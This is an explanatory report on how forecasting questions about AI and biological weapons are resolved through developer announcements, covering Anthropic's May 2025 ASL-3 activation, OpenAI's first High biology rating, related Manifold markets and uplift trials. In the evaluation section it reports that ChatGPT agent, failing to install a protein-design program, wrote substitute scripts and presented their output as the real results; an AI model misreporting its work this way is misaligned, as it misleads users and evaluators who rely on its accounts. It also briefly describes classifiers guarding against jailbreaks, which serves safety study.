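# Developer Declarations and Government Findings as Ways to Resolve Forecasting Questions on AI and Biological Weapons

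## How a forecasting question is settled, and why AI-biology questions rely on announcements

Forecasting questions about artificial intelligence and biological weapons ask people to estimate the probability or date of a future event, such as an AI model becoming able to help an amateur produce a known pathogen. Because nobody can observe that ability directly, question writers use a public event as a proxy. This is often an announcement by a company that builds the models, chiefly OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) or Anthropic (the maker of Claude), and sometimes a finding by a government institute. For example, Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had activated its "ASL-3" protections, and OpenAI announced its first "High" rating in biology that July. Forecasters have to estimate both what a model can do and what its developer will decide to publish about it, since the published account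 may not match the model's ability.

### The parts of a question

Several kinds of forum host these questions. Metaculus is a website that collects probability forecasts from volunteers, combines them and scores each forecaster once the question is settled. Manifold is a play-money prediction market, where the price of a Yes share serves as the crowd's probability. Researchers also ask chosen panels of experts for estimates, sometimes on matters that no one will ever be able to check.

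A forecasting question needs resolution criteria, a resolution source, a deadline and a resolver. *AI and Biological Risk*, a post from the second half of 2025 on the newsletter *Forecasting AI Futures*, lists a question on whether OpenAI would report, by 31 December 2025, a system with a "pre-mitigation" score of High or above on CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). "Pre-mitigation" means before the company adds its safeguards. Forecasters gave it 65%. The resolution criteria are the written conditions for a Yes, which here specify the score, the risk category and that the score is pre-mitigation. The resolution source is whatever OpenAI publishes, and the deadline is the last day of the year. The resolver is the person or platform that applies the criteria to the source and records the outcome. Staff do this on Metaculus, while on Manifold it is usually the user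 who wrote the question.

The remaining part is a rule for N/A, which cancels a question without scoring it, usually because its terms no longer apply. This rule matters when a company edits its policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the document that defines High, has no CBRN category. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, tracks biological and chemical capability together and places nuclear and radiological risks on a separate list of research topics. If a question asks about a High rating on CBRN, a sensible resolver would probably accept a High rating in biology, but another could cancel the question. Unless the question's writer specifies what to do, forecasters are partly predicting the resolver's decision.

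The standard measure of accuracy for Yes/No questions is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, fᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and anyone who answers 50% every time gets 0.25. *AI and Biological Risk* also lists a question on whether Anthropic would announce before the end of 2025 that one of its systems "is ASL-3", with a forecast of 37%. That forecast scores (0.37 − 1)² = 0.397 if the question resolves Yes and 0.37² = 0.137 if it resolves No, and it gets no score if the question resolves N/A. The resolver's reading of "is ASL-3" can therefore affect the score more than the forecasters' knowledge of biology does.

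### Why writers avoid asking about attacks

The most direct question would be whether someone will use AI to carry out a biological attack, but such attacks are rare, and rare events make poor forecasting questions. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median biology expert put the annual risk of a human-caused biological catastrophe at 0.3%, counting only events with more than 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median rose to 2.3% when the experts assumed that AI could draw up plausible attack plans, help one in ten non-experts synthesise influenza virus, and help non-experts obtain dangerous DNA fragments nine times in ten. *AI and Biological Risk* reports both figures.

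If the experts are right about that jump and the annual risk is 2.3%, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.977 to the tenth power, or about 79%. At 0.3% a year, it is 97%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore favour the lower figure by odds of only about 1.2 to 1, which is very weak evidence. Brier scores would not reliably separate the two forecasts either. If an event has a true probability q, a forecast f has an expected score of (f − q)² + q(1 − q), and only the first term depends on the forecast. When the true probability is 2.3%, a forecast of 0.3% does worse by an average of 0.0004, which is much smaller than the variation due to chance.

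Causes are also hard to establish. Scientists still disagree about whether Covid-19 began with a laboratory accident, and that dispute is only about where a pathogen came from. To settle a question about an AI-enabled attack, an investigator would have to show who was responsible, that they used a model, and that they would have failed without it. Some of the evidence would probably be in the developer's logs, so even this question might depend on a company's statement.

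Forecasters working on a question that stays open until 2050 must also wait decades to find out whether their reasoning was good, and a government that wanted a warning gets its answer only when the disaster happens.

Question writers look for an earlier, dated signal. A controlled laboratory trial would be the most informative, but trials are slow and expensive, and when *AI and Biological Risk* appeared nobody had run the influenza trial with a leading model. Scores on written tests are plentiful, but good answers about virology protocols do not translate directly into success in the laboratory. A developer's announcement is more practical because it is public and dated, and the people who make it have seen test results that outsiders have not. It also uses fixed terms, since both companies have policies that name in advance the levels of ability they consider dangerous.

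### From test to announcement

Anthropic says its policy is based on "if-then" commitments, meaning that if a model exceeds a certain level of capability, stricter safeguards follow. OpenAI's framework has the same structure, and its procedure is easier to follow step by step.

Before a release, OpenAI's staff run automated tests on a version of the model that seldom refuses dangerous requests, using the best available supporting software, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached the dangerous level. The staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a deeper study, such as probing by human experts or a laboratory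 experiment. If the model has crossed the threshold, a second report describes the safeguards, and the group recommends for or against release. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, overseen by a board committee. The company then publishes its results and reasoning, usually in the system card, the report that accompanies a new model. It may redact or summarise what it considers sensitive. By November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model also had to pass one safety review before employees could use it outside research and another before it reached customers.

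Test scores inform this decision but don't settle it, because OpenAI provides for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests are. For example, OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development released on 30 October 2026, as High. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, the model got 78.3% right, just under the indicative threshold of 80%. OpenAI also calculated a second score of 85.0% by counting every refusal as a correct answer, reasoning that safety training may hide what a model knows. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that with this adjustment the model passed the thresholds on three of four tests. The adjustment seems reasonable, but OpenAI chose to make it, and on this test it moved the model's score from below the threshold to above it.

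Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) requires the company to check first whether a new model is notably more capable than the last one it examined in full. If so, the company runs a comprehensive assessment and tries to show that the model is sufficiently far below each Capability Threshold. If it cannot show this, it will "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It then applies AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights (the numerical parameters that define it). It also carries out a follow-up assessment to confirm that the next level is unnecessary. The company can therefore apply ASL-3 safeguards even if no one there has concluded that the model is dangerous.

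Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, adds Risk Reports that discuss the company's models together every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Under either company's policy, outside experts may test models or comment on the reports, but they do not make the final decision.

### The thresholds

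Both companies define one threshold around novices and another around experts. Anthropic calls its 2026 pair CB-1 and CB-2 for short. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary, matches CB-1 to its definition. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company documents, matches CB-2 to its definition.

| Policy and date | Novice threshold | Expert threshold |
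|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, 15 April 2025 | **High:** meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables people with a basic technical background to create known biological or chemical threats | **Critical:** enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat; or, connected to tools, completes the making of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention |
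| Anthropic, version 2.2, 14 May 2025 | **CBRN-3:** significantly helps people with a basic technical background create or obtain, and deploy, CBRN weapons | **CBRN-4:** substantially uplifts the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes that have expert teams |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | **CB-1:** significantly helps people with a basic technical background create or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | **CB-2:** substitutes for scarce world-leading specialists, so that a well-resourced team could design and deploy a novel weapon with consequences at least comparable to Covid-19 |

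Developers can change this wording. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy before the July one, dated from September 2023 to May 2026, and the company redefined its expert threshold during these revisions. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework too, although it was still using the High label at the end of October.

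*AI and Biological Risk* treats OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CBRN-3 as one threshold, and OpenAI's Critical and Anthropic's CBRN-4 as another. The first pairing, which covers help to novices, is a fair approximation, although Anthropic's definition also requires help with deploying the weapon, while OpenAI's requires only help with creating the threat. The second pairing, which covers experts, is too loose to settle a question. Critical can apply to a model that helps a single expert or works without any human, while CBRN-4 concerns state programmes. A model might meet one definition and not the other, so a question about "the expert threshold" has to specify which company's definition it uses, and which version.

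All six definitions depend on what a model adds to what people could already do. This is usually called uplift, meaning how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the same person without it. No one can observe the same person both ways, so a trial compares two similar groups. If 4 of 100 biology graduates complete a difficult laboratory task with textbooks and the internet, and 12 of another 100 complete it with the new model as well, the uplift is threefold, or 8 percentage points. But if 8 in 100 would have succeeded with an older AI model, the new model's uplift over that group is only 1.5-fold, or 4 points. The measured uplift therefore depends heavily on the baseline. OpenAI's High threshold compares a model with the tools of 2021, whereas the CB-2 definition suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

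The definitions contain no number for "significant" or "meaningful" uplift, so test designers have to supply one. In a planning trial for Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's 2025 models, the group without the model scored 25%, and the model raised scores 2.53-fold, to about 63%. Anthropic had set the mark for serious risk at fivefold. No model could have reached that mark on an ordinary percentage scale, because five times 25% is 125%. *AI and Biological Risk*, following the research group Epoch AI, therefore infers that the scale must have run past 100%. The trial also scored only plans and did not measure how many participants could have carried them out.

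### Four statements that sound alike

The question of whether an Anthropic system "is ASL-3" is ambiguous. ASL-3 is a set of safeguards, so the phrase could mean that Anthropic had applied them or that it had found the capability that calls for them. A declaration is any public statement by a developer about a model's risk level or safeguards. It can contain any of at least four claims, and the criteria have to specify which of them count.

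A company may say that it has activated safeguards. This statement describes the company's own conduct, and outsiders can check parts of it. It implies little about the model, because a company can apply a threshold's safeguards when it merely cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, a practice called precautionary activation.

When a company says that a model has crossed a threshold, it is making a determination, which is a judgement about the model's ability. A question about capability would ideally resolve on a determination, but developers hedge them. *CB Threat Models* lists the CB-1 threshold as "likely crossed" for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model. If a question's criteria require "crossed", the resolver would have to decide whether "likely crossed" is enough.

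When a company says it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it is describing the limits of its evidence, and later evidence can push the judgement in either direction. In the clearest example, from cybersecurity, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold. A question with a deadline of 31 August would have resolved Yes if its criteria accepted "cannot rule out" and No if they required a determination.

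Finally, a company may say that it has ruled out a crossing, which is also a determination. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, which is not a biology threshold. It added that ruling out the threshold with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A company that publishes nothing about a threshold has made none of these four statements, but a question that defaults to No at its deadline will resolve the same way as if the company had found the model safe.

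## Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 protections in May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released two models, Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. It put Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards, which it had not applied to any earlier model, and kept Sonnet 4 under the baseline set, ASL-2. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 required the stricter protections, so the activation was precautionary. Several Manifold markets depended on whether or when a model would be "ASL-3", and their creators disagreed about whether a precautionary activation counted.

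### The safeguards

The main safeguard against misuse is a set of "Constitutional Classifiers", separate language models that monitor Opus 4's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of answers in real time. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a technical report released with the model, explains how the company built them. Staff sorted uses of the model into prohibited, permissible but relevant to weapons, and clearly permissible. They generated artificial examples of each kind and trained the classifiers on them. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the CBRN-3 threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

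The classifiers are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's defences. Anthropic did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up, because experts had told it that a person making a weapon would mostly benefit from repeated help over a long period. The company also monitors past conversations, pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks, and has vendors watch forums and black markets for such jailbreaks. Vetted organisations can get exemptions if the classifiers would obstruct legitimate research.

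Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. For example, two people must authorise access to the model weights. The company also limits how fast data can leave its secure systems. Because the weights are a very large file, this limit gives staff time to notice a theft. Outsiders can test whether Opus 4 refuses a question about pathogens, but they mostly have to rely on Anthropic's own account of its security controls.

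### The tests behind the decision

Anthropic had largely decided to activate ASL-3 protections before it had the test results. It had released its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under ASL-2 after concluding that the model was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold. After that launch, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protections "even if we had not yet determined that they were necessary". It expected to have to debug the safeguards and wanted them working before they were needed. A forecaster who knew of this plan in April 2025 could have predicted the activation with some confidence without knowing Opus 4's biology scores.

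The tests did give the company a reason not to drop the plan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes how one team tested several versions of the model during training and reported the highest scores that any version had reached. A second team criticised the report before the final decision. Anthropic had set marks in advance for most of the tests on novices:

| Test | Marks set by Anthropic | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
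|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with human participants | 2.8-fold uplift or less is acceptable; fivefold or more adds significant risk | 2.53-fold | 1.70-fold |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out; above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same marks | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions on biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | A workable design that gets past several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |

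Opus 4 passed a "rule-in" mark only once, on the first virology task. On the questions about biological weapons, it did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, which had beaten the experts on 18 of them, though Anthropic considered the human grading of that test unreliable. Sonnet 4 scored between the "rule-out" and "rule-in" marks on both virology tasks, a range in which Anthropic's rule calls for further evaluation. The marks alone do not explain why Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 and ASL-2 to Sonnet 4.

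The company relied on the overall pattern and on expert opinion. Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte questioned the models over three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of acquiring a biological weapon, while Sonnet 4 showed only some improvement. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. This evidence supports Anthropic's statement that it could no longer rule out CBRN-3, but it would not have supported a determination that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

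### The acquisition-planning trial

The planning trial was the test closest to the definition of CBRN-3, because it measured what people could do with the model. Groups of eight to ten participants, recruited through the contracting firms SepalAI and Mercor, had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources. The other participants also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed and its extended reasoning and research tools available. Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric of the key steps.

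The control group averaged 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Opus 4's uplift was below the 2.8-fold threshold for acceptable risk, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3 protections.

That caution seems right, because the groups were small. Anthropic gave a margin of 13 points either way for both the control group and the Opus 4 group. At the extremes of those margins, the uplift could be as low as 1.3-fold (averages of 38% for the control group and 50% for Opus 4), which is below both marks, or as high as 6.3-fold (12% and 76%), which is above both. Every participant also made at least one error that the graders classed as critical, so a score of 63% does not mean that 63% of the plans would have worked.

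Ho and Berg (2025), in the Epoch AI article *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, objected that the fivefold mark would require a score of 125%. They allowed that this could make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic had not published the range of the scale or the rubric, or explained where the marks came from.

Anthropic also stated the upper mark as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which is no clearer. If raw uplift is the assisted score minus the control score, which was 25%, a participant would need to score 105%. Ho and Berg suggested that the company may have divided that difference by the assisted score. A fivefold rise would then give (5 − 1)/5 = 0.8 whatever the control score, so the two marks would be equivalent. By this formula, Opus 4's result is (63 − 25)/63, or about 0.6.

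Anthropic may have first set its thresholds for real attacks. It attributed them to its "threat analysis" and said that it had adopted a similar threshold for the text-based trial to be conservative, since written plans are a much weaker proxy for a real attack. The unaided chance of success in a real attack is presumably tiny, so a fivefold rise from 1% to 5% is possible. If Anthropic applied the same fivefold threshold to an exercise where the control group already scores 25%, the threshold became unreachable, because it would require a score of 125%. This is only one possible explanation, but a later trial gives it some support. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, lists average "fractional" scores from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for the best group, which suggests a scale that ends at 1.

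If the 2025 scale also ended at 100%, the trial could have shown that Opus 4 was safe enough, but not that it added significant risk. Anthropic would have needed other tests to determine that the model had crossed CBRN-3.

Anthropic discussed the trial again that September in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), but did not address the arithmetic. It emphasised that people with Opus 4 had scored much higher than the control group and made substantially fewer critical errors, but conceded that written trials are imperfect proxies. It also described a small laboratory pilot from 2024, with eight participants, in which access to Claude made no visible difference. Everyone did surprisingly well, including the people who had only the internet. The tasks were fairly basic, and Anthropic said the pilot was not strong evidence either way.

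Ho and Berg could make their criticism only because Anthropic had published its test thresholds. They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not given clear risk thresholds for individual tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven developers in July 2025, listed a human uplift trial for Anthropic and none for the other six.

Ho and Berg also thought that the activation was largely justified. In their view, a low score on the existing tests is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because the tests leave out hands-on skill and laboratory access. By 2025 the leading models were scoring high on many of these tests, which made it reasonable to say that a danger could not be ruled out but gave little support for saying that a model had crossed a threshold.

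### The market that required an assertion "without hedging"

Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* defined "announce" as public messaging from Anthropic or its leadership that "clearly, credibly, and without hedging" asserts that one of its systems is ASL-3, so failing to rule out the danger would not be enough. Without such an assertion by the end of 2025, the market would resolve No on 1 January 2026.

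After the release, the creator quoted Anthropic's statement that it had activated the ASL-3 standards and proposed to resolve the question Yes the next morning unless someone objected. A trader objected that Anthropic was not claiming that Opus 4 "is ASL-3" and quoted the company's caveat that it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold. The creator agreed that this was significant hedging and decided to wait for a final determination. The criteria already covered this case, but the creator had at first overlooked the relevant words.

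Statements by Anthropic's leaders could also have counted. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025), quotes an interview that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave to *TIME* on the day Opus 4 was released. Kaplan said that someone could try to synthesise something like Covid-19 or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". This is more alarming than the official announcement, but "suggests" and "might" are hedges too.

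Another difficulty was that the market took its definition of ASL-3 from Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which applied the term to systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that show "low-level autonomous capabilities". Anthropic later restructured the policy. Under the new version, according to the commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, crossing the CBRN threshold triggers ASL-3 safeguards, while the ability to do two to eight hours of expert software work is a checkpoint on the way to more serious autonomy. After this change, ASL-3 was a level of protection and no longer strictly a kind of model. Even if Anthropic had been certain about Opus 4, it would more naturally have announced that the model had reached CBRN-3 than that it "is ASL-3". One early commenter on the market had expected the old autonomy criterion to be met by 2025, so some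 of the early Yes bets may have had nothing to do with biology.

Saved copies of the Manifold market's page show several prices. Their stored dates are unreliable, but the number of traders normally only rises, so it probably indicates their order. The price was 59% with 20 traders, 72% with 27, and 89% with 36. The comments still did not mention the announcement in the 27-trader copy, and the exchange about hedging had taken place by the 36-trader copy. The 37% figure comes from *AI and Biological Risk*, which appeared after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

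The fall from 89% to 37% probably had more to do with the creator than with Opus 4. The price can be split into two parts. Let r be the probability that the creator will eventually accept the May announcement, and d the probability that Anthropic will make a plain assertion before the deadline if the creator does not:

price = r + (1 − r) × d

If d was 20% throughout, a price of 89% implies that r was about 86%, and a price of 37% implies that r was about 21%. In that case, traders became much less confident that the creator would say Yes, while their view of Anthropic did not change. Other values of d would also fit, and with so few traders, a single large bet could have moved the price. In any case, it would be a mistake to read the 37% as the probability that Anthropic had a dangerous model.

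No saved copy shows how the market resolved. In the latest copy, judging by trader count, it was still open at 89% and the creator was waiting for a determination. Anthropic had not supplied one by 5 September, when it again called the activation "a precautionary measure". If Anthropic made no unhedged assertion by the end of December, the written criteria required the market to resolve No.

### The same announcement under other criteria

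Zvi Mowshowitz created the Manifold market *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3*. He used the same 2023 definition but promised to resolve the market by his best judgement, giving large weight to what Anthropic said. He resolved it Yes on 23 May 2025, the day after the release. A trader had objected that the market was about ASL-3 capabilities, not safety measures, the same caveat that stopped the other creator. Mowshowitz replied that if Anthropic had to deploy ASL-3 precautions, that made the model ASL-3, because "that's how actual danger works".

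He argues that a company which can no longer show that a model is safe should treat it as dangerous, and that forecasters should do the same. That is a sensible way to handle risk, but it makes the market an unreliable record of what models can do. Anthropic had planned to protect its next flagship anyway, so the statement that it "had to" deploy the precautions is only partly true. A forecaster who gave 90% to both markets would get a Brier score of 0.01 on Mowshowitz's and, if the first market resolved No, 0.81 on that one.

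Any credible research institution could have triggered Manifold's question *When will there first be an AI system that qualifies as ASL-3?*, as long as it or another credible institution explicitly referred to the ASL framework. The answer would be the quarter in which the model finished training, and the creator would wait six months in case someone reported an older model that qualified. On 25 May the creator provisionally accepted Anthropic's announcement and began the six-month wait. The announcement would stop counting if Anthropic re-evaluated Opus 4 as ASL-2 during that time. The market resolved to "Other" on 24 November because the listed answers ended with the first quarter of 2025.

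Anthropic had said that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold, and under these rules the creator treated that statement as a qualifying disclosure after six months without a correction. In the market that required an unhedged assertion, the lack of a correction favoured No. Accepting a broader range of sources made little difference, since the statement that started the countdown still came from Anthropic.

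Two more markets required Anthropic to disclose that it had trained a model and "found it to qualify" for ASL-3. In Manifold's *The first Anthropic-trained AI system to qualify as ASL-3*, traders bet on whether misuse or autonomy would be the reason. Three weeks before the release, the market's creator translated the old definition into the new policy's terms, so that Yes required Anthropic to claim that it had passed its CBRN threshold before its thresholds for AI research or software work. When a trader asked whether the May announcement resolved the market, the creator called this "a bit dicey" but answered "not yet", quoting the caveat. This seems correct, because a company still evaluating a model has not found it to qualify.

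Manifold's *When will Anthropic first train an AI system that they claim qualifies* used almost the same wording, but forecasters had to predict a date. Its creator specified that the market would resolve N/A a year after Anthropic adopted a policy that prevented disclosure, and "Never" if the company stopped building AI systems. The rules didn't cover the possibility that Anthropic would disclose a great deal but leave the question undecided.

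Another market did not depend on an official finding. Manifold's *When will there first be a credible report that an AI system* was about the date of the first public report with credible evidence that a model is ASL-3. That report could come before any consensus on whether the evidence should count. In one saved copy, traders gave 76% to the second quarter of 2025, the quarter of the release. Evidence can be credible without being conclusive, so Anthropic's test results could satisfy the market's wording even though its announcement contained no determination. The resolver would still have had to judge the results, including those from a trial with a secret rubric.

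### Changes to the policy around the release

The caveat also affected a dispute over whether Anthropic had kept a promise. The company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and included a commitment to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Lovely argued on the day of the release that Anthropic had abandoned this commitment, because it was treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model but its policy at the time, updated on 14 May, did not publicly define ASL-4.

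An Anthropic spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was outdated, and that an October 2024 revision had redefined the levels as increasingly strict sets of safeguards, so the company would no longer have to define the next level in advance. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, saying that the board must approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy does define the capability thresholds for ASL-4.

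Lovely accepted this last point but said that the 2023 promise had been more specific. Anthropic had also promised to define "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching the next level, and the current policy did not include them in detail. He also complained that the company's main list of versions did not flag the removal of the promise. The removal was shown only in a marked-up document linked from the same page.

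Lovely has the stronger argument about the original wording. Capability thresholds define what would be dangerous, but without specified tests it is hard to check a company's claim that a model falls short of them. Anthropic is right that it had replaced the promise through its own procedure seven months before the release. A commenter on Lovely's article suggested that if Anthropic had only treated Opus 4 as though it had reached ASL-3, it might not technically have reached ASL-3, and the promise might not yet have been due. Whether the promise was due therefore depended on the same ambiguity that affected the markets. Anthropic had reached ASL-3 on 22 May by Mowshowitz's reading, but not by that of the market creators who waited for a determination.

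The 14 May version also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, eight days before Anthropic announced that it was meeting that standard. Another commenter on the article called this a quiet weakening of the requirements, and Lovely replied that he thought it was a more significant retreat than the one he had written about. In the announcement, Anthropic listed better protection against "more sophisticated insider threats" among the work still to be done.

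The timing matters because Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause training or delay deployment whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for a given level. If a company can adjust those procedures shortly before a launch, the commitment restricts it less. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the policy's third version, includes among its criticisms that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

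Anthropic may have had good reasons for the edit, since a standard written before anyone has tried to meet it will probably need correcting. Even so, if a question had opened in April 2025 on whether Anthropic would meet its ASL-3 security standard, forecasters would have read stricter requirements than the ones that applied on 22 May. Unless the question specified a version of the policy, the edit would have made a Yes more likely without any improvement in Anthropic's security.

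## OpenAI's first High rating in biology, July 2025

Eight weeks after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, OpenAI made a very similar announcement when it released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. The model can browse the web, run code and read a user's connected files while it works through a long task. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had decided to "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry and was activating the associated safeguards. OpenAI defined High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could do this.

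Months earlier, 421 forecasters had been asked in a survey whether OpenAI would report a High score by the end of 2025. OpenAI then replaced the policy the question referred to. The survey's organisers first said they would be unable to resolve the question, but later resolved it Yes.

### Five months of warnings

OpenAI had signalled the rating well in advance. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) quotes OpenAI's assessment of Deep Research, a tool from early 2025 that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". In April it released the models o3 and o4-mini and rated both below High.

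The clearest warning came on 18 June, 29 days before the release of ChatGPT agent, when OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected "upcoming AI models" to reach High. It described the safeguards it was preparing, including training models to withhold step-by-step laboratory detail from the general public, monitors that block suspicious answers, and tighter security around the model weights. OpenAI had already put early versions of these safeguards on o3 and other models that it rated below High. Like Anthropic, it was building protections before deciding that any model needed them, so the High rating probably required less extra work in July than it would have in January.

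OpenAI executives made the same prediction to the news site Axios. Fortune (2025) reported it with two errors that would matter to a forecaster. It wrote that OpenAI expected some models to reach its "highest risk tier", but OpenAI was predicting High, and the highest tier is Critical. It also described the people the models might help as having no scientific background, whereas OpenAI's definition concerns novices with basic relevant training.

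OpenAI explained the rating by arguing that several recent improvements, each of which might look minor, could together move a model past the threshold. ChatGPT agent was only slightly better than earlier models, but those were already close to the threshold.

This is a sensible rule for a company that compares each model with the one before, because otherwise the company could pass the threshold without ever seeing a large jump. But OpenAI could have used the same argument to rate o3 as High in April, or to wait for one more release. The date of the rating therefore depended partly on how cautious the company wanted to be, which a forecaster also had to predict.

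The decision also fits awkwardly into OpenAI's procedure, under which the Safety Advisory Group should either reach a conclusion about the threshold or ask for a deeper study. Treating a launch as High without definitive evidence falls between the two. Like Anthropic's announcement, the decision was a precaution, not a determination that the model had reached the threshold.

### The evaluations behind it

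OpenAI ran most of its biology tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it had trained not to refuse dangerous requests. Four of the tests were written examinations:

| Test | Human comparison | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on five stages of creating a biological threat | None reported | Above 20% at every stage, as was o3 with web access |
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions, some with images | Average score 40% | Above the human average, but no higher than earlier models |
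| 108 open questions about faulty laboratory protocols | Median expert 42%, expert consensus 54% | Best of the models tested, but below both |
| Multiple-choice questions on knowledge gained through practice | 80th-percentile expert 63%, expert consensus 80% | Between the two |

These results are mixed and do not separate ChatGPT agent very clearly from its predecessors. Even GPT-4o, a much older model, beat the human average on the virology questions, so passing that mark cannot explain the new rating in July.

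Such comparisons are sensitive to "contamination", meaning cases in which a model can find the answer online without solving the problem. On the protocol questions, OpenAI had previously reported 43% for o3 with web access, just above the median expert's 42%. After more work to remove contamination, it revised o3's score to below the median expert's, although the model had not changed.

Outside specialists supplied the rest of the evidence. Eight members of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found ChatGPT agent better than o3 at tasks that depended on finding and combining many sources, and roughly as good at other tasks. On ten very hard questions that required a thorough search of the literature, the agent got four right, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs. SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong. If o3 had a 15% chance on each question, it would get four or more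 right about one time in twenty, so the result suggests a real improvement but is far from conclusive.

Two problems affected other SecureBio tests. Partway through the assessment, the agent began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds, without its usual chain of searches and calculations, and it did worse than o3 on two sets of questions. The tests may therefore have understated what the model could do. In another exercise, the agent failed to install a protein-design program, wrote substitute scripts, and presented their output as the real program's results. This would be a serious obstacle for a novice, who might not notice the deception.

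A separate group of experts from Signature Science, a national security company, tested whether the model could help design new biological threats. They rated none of its attempts as Critical. The model summarised published work well, but it did not add significantly to existing resources for designing something new, feasible and dangerous.

The test closest to OpenAI's definition of High was a survey of seven biosafety and biosecurity experts, who each used the helpful-only model for three to five hours and then judged how much it would help different kinds of users. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. They saw substantial potential for uplift, especially for graduate students and for researchers from other fields with laboratory experience. Less experienced users, such as undergraduates with some biology, would still need practical skills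 and judgement. The experts also found errors that could set back a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars, though they worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

This evidence points to uplift mainly for people with more training than the novices in OpenAI's threshold, and it consists of estimates. No novices took part in any of the biology evaluations OpenAI reported, so nobody measured what a novice could do with and without ChatGPT agent. Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4 had at least compared groups of people with and without the model. In its June post, OpenAI had said it was still investing in laboratory studies with novices on harmless substitute tasks.

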